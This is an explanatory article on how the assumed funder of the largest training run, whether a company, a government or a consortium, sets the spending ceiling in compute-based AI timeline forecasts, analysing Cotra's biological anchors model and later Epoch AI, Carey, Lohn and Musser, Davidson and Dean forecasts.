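# How the assumed funder changes the spending ceiling in compute-based AI timeline forecasts

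## What a spending ceiling does in an AI timeline model

A compute-based AI timeline model forecasts the first year in which someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Training means running an AI system through enormous numbers of examples and adjusting it along the way. Forecasters measure the size of a training run in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Chips and electricity cost money, so the model needs an assumed spending ceiling, which is the most anyone would spend on computation for one training run in a given year.

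Several later forecasts start from the biological anchors model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked when an AI project could obtain enough computation to train a transformative model. Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI computing, split her question into two parts in an illustrated summary in 2022. The first is how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. The second, which includes the spending ceiling, is how likely it is that anyone can afford that much computation in a given year.

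Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, says that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do would have cost something like a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. If $1 trillion is the most anyone will ever pay, cheaper chips and better algorithms have to cut that cost by a factor of a million. If the limit is $10 billion, they have to cut it by a factor of a hundred million, which takes longer. Karnofsky also warned that, besides paying for the computation, a developer must hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model enormous numbers of tries at the task. The year in which training becomes affordable is therefore a proxy for the year in which transformative AI arrives.

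### The training requirement

The training requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI. Nobody knows this number, so forecasters estimate it as a probability distribution. Cotra derived hers from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. For the family of hypotheses she weights most heavily, the median ranges from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on the "effective horizon length". Cotra uses this term for roughly how much activity it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

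Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* estimates the computation requirement another way, starting from scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's errors to its size and training data. It uses them to estimate how much computation it would take to produce scientific writing that a human judge could not reliably tell from an expert's. It treats the result as a soft upper bound, since someone may find a method that needs less computation than imitating human text.

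How much the ceiling matters depends heavily on the width of the distribution over compute requirements. A requirement near 10³¹ FLOP may become affordable before spending reaches the ceiling, but one near 10³⁸ FLOP almost certainly will not, so its date depends on where the forecaster set the ceiling.

### From dollars to effective compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two steps from money to capability. Hardware price performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how well the trained model performs for a given number of operations.

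The hardware step uses a rate measured in FLOP per dollar. In its interactive model, Epoch AI calculates this rate by multiplying a top graphics processor's operations per second by the number of seconds it stays in use, then dividing by a price of $5,000. The result is about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2023.

The algorithmic step produces effective compute, which is training FLOP adjusted for better algorithms. If a later year's algorithms reach a given result with a tenth of the operations that the base year's algorithms needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that later year counts as 10²⁷ effective FLOP. The forecaster has to state the training requirement in terms of the same base year's algorithms, which is 2020 for Cotra and 2023 for Epoch AI's model. Some forecasters instead apply the algorithmic gain to the requirement. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, for example,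 describes a requirement that falls as algorithms improve and a largest run that grows until the two meet. Dividing the requirement by the algorithmic gain gives the same date as multiplying the computation by it, but doing both counts the gain twice.

According to the description of Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, effective compute is a simplification that reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and leaves out how improvements differ across scales of computation. This matters for the choice of funder because a gain researchers measured on small runs may not carry over to a run that only a government could afford.

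### The formula

Put together, the model comes to this:

effective compute(t) = spending(t) × FLOP per dollar(t) × algorithmic gain(t)

spending(t) = the smaller of path(t) and ceiling(t)

Arrival is the first year t in which effective compute reaches the training requirement. The spending path is the assumed growth in spending on the largest training run until that spending reaches the ceiling. From then on, the ceiling binds, meaning that it limits the forecast.

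Epoch AI uses the same product of three factors. Its program draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the product year by year, and records when it exceeds the requirement. The program repeats this many times, and the probability of transformative AI by a given year is the percentage of draws in which the product has exceeded the requirement by then. Some accounts, such as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, count the length of the training run as a separate factor. In the three-factor version, a longer run either costs more or gets more operations out of chips the funder already owns, so its length is counted under spending or FLOP per dollar.

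### A worked example

This example uses invented, round numbers. In year 0, the largest training run costs $1 billion, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Spending doubles every year. FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic gain each double every two years, so together they double effective compute per dollar every year. The spending ceiling is $32 billion.

| Year | Spending path | Effective FLOP, no ceiling | Spending under the ceiling | Effective FLOP under the ceiling |
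|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | $1 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | $16 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | $16 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 | $32 billion | 1.0 × 10³⁰ | $32 billion | 1.0 × 10³⁰ |
| 10 | $1,024 billion | 1.0 × 10³³ | $32 billion | 3.3 × 10³¹ |
| 15 | $32,768 billion | 1.1 × 10³⁶ | $32 billion | 1.0 × 10³³ |

If the training requirement is 10²⁹ FLOP, arrival comes in year 4 with or without the ceiling, because spending has not reached the ceiling by then. Raising the ceiling to $1 trillion would not change the date either. If the requirement is 10³³ FLOP, arrival comes in year 10 without a ceiling and in year 15 with one. With the ceiling, effective compute quadruples each year until year 5 and then only doubles each year, because spending stops growing. If the model uses a probability distribution over requirements instead of a single requirement, the ceiling does not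 change the probability of arrival by any year up to year 5, but it lowers the probability of arrival by each later year.

Forecasters want a ceiling because projected spending can become implausibly large without one. In the column without a ceiling, spending would reach $131 trillion by year 17, more than the $117 trillion that Epoch AI uses for world output in 2023.

Many ceilings rise with the economy. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* summarises Cotra's model as one in which spending growth slows, hits a cap at 1% of GDP and then follows GDP growth of 3% a year. That adds little compared with a yearly doubling, so a $32 billion ceiling that rose by 3% a year would still leave arrival in year 15.

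Having spending follow its path until it abruptly stops at the ceiling is a simplification. Epoch AI makes spending level off gradually, setting it at l × (1 − exp(−v/l)), where v is the path and l the ceiling. This formula lowers spending by about 5% when the path is at a tenth of the ceiling and by 37% when the two are equal, which would reduce year 5 spending in the example from $32 billion to $20 billion. With a soft ceiling like this, it is only approximately true that the ceiling has no effect before it binds, although both arrival dates in the example stay the same.

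The effect of a higher ceiling depends on the rest of the model. Multiplying a binding ceiling by k brings arrival forward by log k ÷ log g years, where g is the yearly growth factor of everything except spending, as long as the new ceiling also binds before arrival. In the example g is 2, so a ceiling 32 times as high brings arrival forward by five years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but that later data showed about 200%. Counting algorithms alone, a tenfold higher ceiling brings arrival forward by nearly nine years at the slower rate and about two at the faster one. Fast algorithmic progress also makes it more likely that the requirement becomes affordable before the ceiling binds.

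Progress in hardware and algorithms may level off too, in which case the spending ceiling can determine whether a requirement is ever met. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that computation prices stop falling after an improvement of six orders of magnitude. Suppose that in the example both kinds of progress stop in year 10. Under the $32 billion ceiling, effective compute then stays at 3.3 × 10³¹ and never reaches a requirement of 10³³. Under a $1 trillion ceiling, it meets that requirement in year 10.

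The simple formula may understate the effect of a binding ceiling because it treats algorithmic gain as independent of money. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the pace of algorithmic progress depend on the computation that researchers use for experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. If one funder pays for both the experiments and the final run, a limit on its money slows both. The paper assumes that computation, not labour, limits algorithmic research, and acknowledges that the model would fail once AI systems could speed up that research without more computation.

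### The funder and its three inputs

The funder is the company, national government, or consortium of companies or governments that the forecaster assumes will pay for the largest training run. A company's spending limit depends on its revenue, its reserves, and what investors and lenders will give it. Forecasters usually express a government's limit as a share of national output, often frontier GDP, which is the yearly output of the largest national economy, currently the United States. They may take that share from a megaproject benchmark, the fraction of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program.

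The categories can overlap. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* describes a project, started by the US government, that pools private computing power and invests a megaproject's share of GDP in computation. Companies would already own much of the equipment, but the government is still the funder because its willingness to pay sets the size of the project.

Changing the assumed funder can change how high the ceiling is, how fast spending rises toward it, and what share of the funder's money goes to a single training run. The table applies each change to the example above.

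| Assumption about the funder | Arrival if 10²⁹ FLOP suffice | Arrival if 10³³ FLOP are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling $32 billion, path doubles every year | Year 4 | Year 15 |
| Ceiling $1 trillion, path doubles every year | Year 4 | Year 10 |
| Ceiling $32 billion, path doubles every two years | Year 5 | Year 15 |
| Ceiling $1 trillion, path doubles every two years | Year 5 | Year 14 |
| As in the top row, but a quarter of the money reaches the run | Year 5 | Year 17 |

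Raising the ceiling matters less when spending grows slowly. With the slow path, a $1 trillion ceiling saves one year instead of five, because spending has only reached $128 billion when the requirement is met. A forecaster who changes the assumed funder from a company to a government and raises the ceiling, but keeps the same spending path, may therefore see little change. Two numbers define the path: the cost of the largest run at the start and a doubling time. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, derived both from superforecasters' median answers about the cost of the largest AI experiment, and used them in Cotra's model in place of her values.

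Only part of an AI project's budget pays for its final training run, because the project also pays for staff, failed attempts and experiments. The project-to-run ratio is the whole cost of the project divided by the cost of computation for that run. In the bottom row of the table the ratio is 4, so a project budget of $32 billion pays for a run of $8 billion. The run's budget is two doublings smaller than the project's, which makes a difference of two years. A consortium also faces the difficulty of pooling, which means using computing power held by several owners for one training run. Four companies that could each pay for an $8 billion run have a joint ceiling of $32 billion only if all their chips can work on the same model.

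## Who pays for training in the 2020 biological anchors model

The funder in Cotra's biological anchors model changes partway through the forecast. Up to 2040, spending on the largest training run grows at a rate Cotra derived from what an AI company could afford. She set the spending ceiling at 1% of frontier GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, both of which the US government paid for. By her estimates, spending reaches that ceiling in the 2040s.

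Cotra forecast spending in the fourth part of her report, *Timelines estimates and responses to objections*. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the main steps of the forecast, with page numbers, and compares Cotra's inputs with superforecasters' answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). When Cotra released the report, she wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had mostly worked on the model's structure and that its numbers were "very much in flux".

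### The company path to 2040

In 2020, Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased model had already cost $2 million to $8 million to train. She expected a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of that year, at least $80 million by the end of 2021, and $1 billion in 2025. This required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google. She also thought several companies could budget for runs of a few hundred million dollars with little to show for the money except promising research results.

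From 2025 she expected slower growth. To find the rate, she estimated what a company could spend in 2040 and worked backwards:

1. By 2025 an AI company has already paid for a $1 billion run. The prospect of training a transformative model gives it an enormous incentive to spend more.
2. The company can draw on its cash, which at the end of 2019 was more than $100 billion at both Microsoft and Alphabet, and can borrow $100 billion to $500 billion more. If AI keeps improving, such companies also grow as a share of the economy. By about 2040, one of them could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train a transformative model.
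3. The whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final run. That leaves about $100 billion for the run itself.
4. Growth from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 means that spending doubles about every two years.

Depending on the project-to-run ratio in the third step, a $300 billion project would pay for a final run of $30 billion to $150 billion, so Cotra's $100 billion assumes either a fairly low ratio or a larger project. The first step's transparent incentive to build a transformative model is also a favourable assumption. Hadshar, giving her personal views in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, called it an upper bound, not a median estimate.

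### The ceiling of 1% of GDP

Cotra set the ceiling for a single training run at about 1% of GDP, based on the cost of past megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo program about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Her ceiling rises by 3% a year, close to the average growth of the US economy over the past few decades.

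Cotra treated project costs differently in the two parts of the forecast. For the company path, she divided the cost of the whole project by 2 to 10 to get the cost of the training run. The megaproject figures are also costs of whole projects, but she did not apply this ratio in the passage that sets the ceiling. If a run costs 1% of GDP and her ratio holds, the whole project costs between 2% and 10% of a year's GDP. A project at 2% would fall between the Manhattan Project and Apollo, while one at 10% would cost nearly three times as much as Apollo.

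### When the ceiling binds

US GDP in 2025 was about $24 trillion in 2020 dollars, the unit Cotra used, so the ceiling for that year is $240 billion. It grows by 3% a year, to $374 billion in 2040 and about $2.2 trillion in 2100. The year when spending reaches the ceiling depends on how quickly spending doubles, and published accounts of the model differ on this. Epoch AI's 2022 summary gives a doubling time of 2 years, as does the passage of the report that Hadshar quotes, but Hadshar's own list of Cotra's inputs gives 2.5 years.

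Neither doubling time takes spending exactly from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040. That hundredfold increase requires 6.64 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.26 years. The table shows the results for all three doubling times if spending grows at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling.

| Doubling time | Largest run in 2030 | Largest run in 2035 | Largest run in 2040 | Ceiling binds | Ceiling at that point |
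|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.7 billion | $32 billion | $181 billion | 2042 | $400 billion |
| 2.26 years | $4.6 billion | $22 billion | $100 billion | End of 2044 | $430 billion |
| 2.5 years | $4 billion | $16 billion | $64 billion | 2047 | $460 billion |

Both published values may be roundings of 2.26, which is almost exactly halfway between them. They may also come from different files. Cotra released a template spreadsheet and best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions, whose inputs may not match the text of the report. Hadshar wrote that she was "a bit confused" about how Cotra arrived at 2.5 years. Anyone who reuses the model should state which doubling time they chose, because the choice moves the binding year by five years.

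It is also unclear whether spending in the model slows down before it reaches the ceiling. Hadshar describes a doubling time that lengthens as spending approaches the cap. The spreadsheet's label for the input supports her description, since "at start of period (2025)" would be an odd way to label a constant doubling time. But when Cotra reviewed Hadshar's post, she confirmed that it made sense to treat the number as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Epoch AI's summary, on which Cotra gave detailed feedback, simply has spending double every two years after 2025, with a cap at 1% of GDP.

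If spending growth slowed gradually, the ceiling would take effect over several years instead of in a single year, but the timing would not change much. The levelling-off formula in Epoch AI's interactive model, applied to Cotra's numbers with an initial doubling time of two years, gives a $143 billion training run in 2040, compared with $181 billion without a slowdown. Spending is at 63% of the ceiling in 2042, when it would have reached the ceiling without a slowdown, and reaches 90% around the start of 2045.

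Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* follows Cotra in treating 1% of GDP as an important level of spending, but fixes it at $233 billion, 1% of US GDP in 2021, rather than letting it grow. If the historical trend continued, the most expensive training run would pass that amount in 2032, though the author's best guess was 2040. Cotra's projected spending, which doubles every two years, would also reach $233 billion in 2040, about a year and a half before it reaches her growing ceiling.

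### Who pays once the ceiling binds

Cotra's wording became less specific about the funder as the forecast went on. For the years up to 2040, she asked what "an AI company" would be willing and able to spend. When she converted the answer into the cost of a training run, she wrote of "an AI project". In the passages about the long run and the 1% ceiling, she referred only to spending on computation and its maximum, without naming a funder.

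Readers have made different assumptions about who pays. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* describes her spending forecast as an estimate of what "large actors (like governments)" would pay to train a transformative AI. That reading fits the megaprojects but not the company accounts behind the two-year doubling. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar considered both governments and companies. She wrote that a country might make an effort on the scale of Apollo, but that governments might also stay out. For a company to spend 1% of GDP, wealth would have to become very concentrated, which might or might not happen. She concluded that 1% was an upper bound and that her own median guess would be lower.

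Cotra's text gives some support to the idea that a company pays throughout. She expected AI companies to grow significantly as a share of the economy, and a large enough company could in principle afford what only governments can afford now. But her estimate of company spending stops short of the ceiling. It ends in 2040 at $100 billion, or 0.27% of that year's GDP, when the ceiling is 3.7 times as high. After 2040, spending keeps rising at the company's rate until it reaches the ceiling, but her argument about what a company can afford doesn't cover those years.

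A training run at the 2042 spending ceiling costs $400 billion. If the whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as the run, a company funding it would need between $800 billion and $4 trillion. Even the lower figure is more than the cash and borrowing that Cotra attributed to a large technology company in 2020, so the company would have to be much bigger by 2042.

If a government pays instead, the spending ceiling is easier to justify, but the gradual path to it is harder to explain. A government that decides on a megaproject does not have to wait for spending to double every two years from $1 billion. It could move to a much larger budget within a few years, as the United States did for the Manhattan Project. Spending would then follow the company path until the decision and jump afterward, but the model includes no such jump. It also leaves out the possibility that no government ever funds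 a megaproject, in which case spending would level off at whatever companies can afford.

The model also assumes that the spending ceiling should be based on a national economy. That is the natural base for a government, but not for a multinational company, which earns revenue across the world economy. The choice is another sign that the ceiling applies to a state's spending, although Cotra did not say so.

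### How much of the forecast depends on the ceiling

The early part of Cotra's forecast depends only on what companies can pay. In Epoch AI's summary of her results, the probability of transformative AI reaches 10% in 2031. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts her best-guess probability for 2036 at 18%. The ceiling hardly affects these numbers, because the largest run on the two-year path in 2036 costs about $45 billion, well below the $332 billion ceiling.

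Her median depends on the ceiling. The model's probability reaches 50% in 2052, five to ten years after spending reaches the ceiling, depending on the doubling time. By 2100 it reaches 78%. More than half of that 78% comes after 2036, and much of it comes after spending has reached the ceiling, which she took from state projects.

A comparison with Cotra's training requirements supports the same conclusion. Hadshar lists Cotra's 2022 estimate of hardware price performance as 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years. At that rate, the $400 billion run of 2042 contains about 1.8 × 10³² FLOP. Cotra also expected algorithmic progress to halve the training requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, which multiplies the run's effective compute by 31 to 400 between 2025 and 2042. The run is therefore equivalent to about 6 × 10³³ to 7 × 10³⁴ effective FLOP.

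The table compares this range with the median requirement under each of Cotra's six hypotheses, using the medians and weights in Epoch AI's summary.

| Hypothesis about the training requirement | Median FLOP | Weight | When the median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation by one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Before the ceiling binds |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | Before the ceiling binds |
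| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | Before the ceiling binds |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Around the time the ceiling binds |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | After the ceiling binds |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | After the ceiling binds |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% of the probability for the possibility that all six hypotheses' compute estimates are far too low. The median estimate of the medium-horizon hypothesis, which has the largest weight, becomes affordable around the time spending reaches its ceiling. At the hardware prices in the original 2020 report, a dollar bought roughly a tenth as many FLOP, so this median also becomes affordable only after spending reaches the ceiling.

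Cotra's best-guess version uses single values for the spending inputs, not probability distributions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes a criticism from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for computation prices and algorithmic efficiency. The spending ceiling has the same problem. If companies might pay 0.3% of GDP and governments 1%, a forecaster could give each a probability, but a single value of 1% leaves out any uncertainty about who the funder is.

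Cotra published conservative and aggressive versions of the model. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists probabilities for 2036 of 2% in the conservative version and 45% in the aggressive one. The two versions differ in several inputs, so the gap between them does not isolate the effect of spending. In the conservative version, the largest training run in 2025 costs $300 million instead of $1 billion.

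### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra published an update in which she moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. According to Hadshar, Cotra made several corrections to her hardware estimate:

- Her reference chip, Nvidia's V100, was already on its way out in 2020, and its successor delivered 2 to 3 times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used rental prices, but large companies pay 2 to 3 times less.
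- She had assumed that training runs use about a third of a chip's theoretical speed, and developers had since raised that to about half.

Together these corrections multiply the number of FLOP per dollar by between 6 and 13.5.

On spending, she moved slightly the other way. A market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard, and she wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than before. A fall in technology shares reduces what a company can borrow or raise from investors, but it has little effect on 1% of national GDP, so her revision made the projected rise in spending less likely without changing the ceiling.

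Starting at $300 million for the largest run in 2025, as in Cotra's conservative version, would not have offset the hardware corrections. It would lower spending on every run before the ceiling by a factor of 3.3, less than the smallest combined correction. If spending doubled every two years, it would reach the ceiling in 2046 instead of 2042. In a later comparison, Hadshar still listed $1 billion in 2025 as Cotra's input and described the same cap at 1% of GDP.

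### How other forecasters judged the spending path

The XPT superforecasters, whom the organisers distinguished from subject experts, expected far less spending than Cotra. Their median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years from their answers for 2024 and 2050. If spending kept growing at that rate, the largest run would cost about $18 billion in 2100, less than 1% of Cotra's ceiling for that year. The ceiling would never limit spending, so it would not matter whether it came from a company or a government. With the superforecasters' median inputs for spending, hardware and algorithms, Cotra's model gives a 20% probability that the necessary computation is attainable by 2050, compared with 46% with her own inputs. Hadshar found that the spending doubling time accounted for more of this gap than any other input.

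In their written arguments, forecasters with low estimates mostly multiplied current costs by a modest factor. Some pointed out that companies were cutting budgets, or that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. Those with high estimates reasoned more like Cotra and expected spending to rise quickly toward company budgets and then toward a megaproject's share of GDP. One team thought it fairly likely that a public project or an international collaboration would eventually form, and compared it to the Manhattan Project and to ITER, the international fusion experiment. Another forecaster expected large expenditures by 2050 "either at the state level or corporation".

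By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run to date had already passed the superforecasters' number for 2024, but it was still less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra expected for 2025. In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, Hadshar therefore chose $650 million in 2025 and a doubling time of three years, which are between the superforecasters' values and Cotra's but closer to Cotra's. With these values and Cotra's ceiling, spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2054.

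*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is more favourable to Cotra, describing her and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of her model in 2023, as "pretty close" on willingness to spend. That judgement relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years.

Crox's comparison is weaker evidence for Cotra's path after 2025 than it may seem. The retrospective gives 3.6-fold a year as the growth in effective compute that she and Davidson expected, but Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.4-fold. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year, computation per dollar grows 1.32-fold, and algorithms improve about 1.3-fold. The 3.6-fold figure must therefore include faster growth than her two-year doubling, either from Davidson's version or from the years before 2025, when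 she expected spending to double every six months. The comparison also cannot test the spending ceiling, because Cotra's projected spending for 2025 was less than half a percent of it.

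## Who pays for training in other compute forecasts

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Their *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argued that absolute limits were still far away, because the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. No single funder controls that much money, so other forecasters asked which funder's budget would run out first.

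### Company and state budgets on the 2018 trend

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, compared a company and a government as funders. He estimated that the computation for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, had cost about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. Assuming that compute doubled every 3.5 months and allowing for cheaper hardware, he concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

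For the US government, Carey set a ceiling of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. For a company, he used $20 billion, about the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The trend could continue for 5 to 6 years if the government paid and about 3.5 to 4.5 years if a company did, so a ceiling ten times as high extended it by little more than a year. Counted from July 2018, a company would reach its ceiling in 2022 or early 2023, and the government in 2023 or 2024.

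Carey's footnotes contain a small error. On his trend, computation grows tenfold every 0.97 years, but he used 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year when he subtracted the fall in prices. With the correct figure, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years and reach each ceiling three to six months earlier.

The funder still affected how far the trend could go. Carey's median estimate for simulating 18 years of a human brain's activity is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The trend would have reached that in 3.5 years, when a company could still just afford it. He also considered a 300-year simulation, because a human would have needed about that long to play AlphaGo Zero's practice games. The trend would have reached the compute for that 14 months later, when only the government could have paid for it.

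*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the 3.4-month trend and priced it at Google's cloud rates without choosing a funder. It noted when the largest run would cost as much as various public projects. By the end of 2021, the trend already implied a run costing more than $450 million.

| Benchmark | Cost | When the largest run would cost as much |
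|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo program | About $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | The whole economy's output for a year | June 2026 |

On the trend, spending doubles every 3.4 months, so it would grow from the cost of the National Ignition Facility to US GDP, roughly 7,500 times as much, in only 44 months. At this rate, an error in a benchmark has little effect on the projected date. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2% of GDP a year, whereas Carey put NASA's entire budget at its 1966 peak at $4.5 billion, or 0.55% of GDP. Using the lower share makes the Apollo date only seven months earlier, in March 2024.

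Falling hardware prices would also do little to delay the point when the largest training run costs as much as US GDP. If the computation that a dollar buys doubled every four years, that point would move from June to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, it would move to May 2027.

The 44 months separate the dates on which spending stops growing, not the arrival dates. If effective compute per dollar doubles every year, as in the earlier worked example, a ceiling 7,500 times as high brings arrival forward by almost 13 years once spending has reached the ceiling in both cases.

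Lohn and Musser also considered the supply of chips as a limit. They estimated that about 35 million AI chips a year went into data centers. On the trend line, a single model would need all of these chips for three years by December 2025, six months before its training cost matched US GDP. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the limit would come only a year later. A government with a larger budget than any company would have faced the same shortage.

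### How the 3.4-month trend turned out

Lohn and Musser predicted that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and suspected that it already had. They were right. According to a forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the preceding three years. In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that that year's largest run cost $61 million, while the trend line had reached $13.25 billion by May.

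The trend broke while training runs cost millions of dollars, far below the budget of a large technology company, so spending had not reached any ceiling in either analysis. The outcome supports the prediction of a slowdown, but it does not show whether a company or a government would have kept paying for longer.

The computation used to train frontier language models has kept growing, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a fivefold yearly increase, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Spending grows more slowly because chips also improve. If spending on the largest run triples each year, it grows 7,500-fold in about eight years. At Cotra's two-year doubling, the same growth takes 26 years. A forecaster who assumes slower growth therefore cannot conclude from the 44-month figure that the choice of ceiling barely affects when spending stops growing.

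### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022) extrapolates training computation directly, which combines the effects of larger budgets and cheaper chips, and sets no explicit spending ceiling. Spending limits enter the forecast only through a "reversion date". The paper assumes that computation will double every six months until around that date, when growth will slow toward the historical rate of about one doubling every 20 months.

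To set the date, Epoch AI repeated Carey's analysis with its own growth rates. In its three scenarios, the fast trend can last about 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly computation gets cheaper. Epoch AI did not name a funder in describing the scenarios. To infer one, the table applies Carey's starting cost of $10 million and his two ceilings to Epoch AI's assumptions about growth and prices.

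| Scenario and its weight | Epoch AI's duration | With Carey's government ceiling | With Carey's company ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware progress, 75% | About 8 years | 8.3 years | 6.4 years |
| Moderate hardware progress, 20% | About 12 years | 12.4 years | 10.2 years |
| Fast hardware progress, 5% | About 18 years | 18.2 years | 15.4 years |

The government ceiling reproduces all three durations. Epoch AI therefore seems to have assumed that a government would be paying for training by the end of the fast trend, even though companies had mostly paid for the runs in its data. With the company ceiling, the slowdown would begin two to three years earlier.

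Without counting algorithmic progress, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run would exceed Cotra's median training requirement in August 2046, with a 95% range from June 2039 to July 2060. It described this as an extrapolation of past trends, not its best guess. The early part of the projection has held up well. Epoch AI projected a largest run of about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025, and xAI released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February of that year.

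In Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, the money for training comes from investors who expect a return, so spending depends on what AI can do. Davidson simulated spending on training runs, software research and hardware research together in a model of the whole economy. Once AI can automate about 6% of cognitive work, investors notice its economic potential and spending accelerates.

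This feedback would be hard to apply to a government. A state might start a megaproject because it fears a rival, long before AI has automated 6% of tasks, or it might do nothing even after investors have committed money. Davidson's main result is also the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of tasks and AI that could automate all of them, rather than an arrival date.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, compared earlier models with its own in *AI Futures Model* (2025). According to this comparison, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both derive the training requirement the same way Cotra does. They add the automation of AI research, which needs compute too, so the funder's money also affects how quickly algorithms improve.

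Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model kept an explicit ceiling but tied it to world output. In the model, the most that anyone would spend on a training run is between 0.0137% and 1.46% of gross world product (80% range). In 2023 that meant about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, with a median of about $165 billion. The lower end is close to Carey's company ceiling. The upper end is about 6% of US GDP, more than the share Cotra gives for all four peak years of Apollo combined. The range is therefore wide enough to include the ceiling for almost any funder, but the model doesn't give separate probabilities for a company, a government and a consortium.

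Epoch AI's documentation gives two growth rates for spending. In the main text, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year. In the technical appendix, it grows by an average of about 63% a year, with a range that matches the estimate Epoch AI said it had replaced in October 2023. Starting from $61 million in 2023, spending would reach the median ceiling around 2030 at the faster rate and around 2040 at the slower one.

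The model's median arrival date is 2029, before spending reaches the median ceiling on either path. Changing the funder would therefore have little effect on the median, unless the new ceiling were near the bottom of the range. It would affect the late dates more, since the model gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2084 or not at all this century.

### Forecasts from 2025

Several forecasters in 2025 used physical and commercial limits instead of national budgets. Dean (2025) started from the supply of chips in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027. He measured it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Advanced packaging, which connects processors to memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory limit the growth in chip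 production to 1.65-fold a year, and better chips account for the rest of the increase.

Dean assumes that a single leading AI company pays for training. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from about 5% to between 15% and 20%, so its computing power grows 3.4-fold a year. He projects that it will spend $16 billion on computation in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027. A separate table of quarterly spending adds up to $120 billion for 2027.

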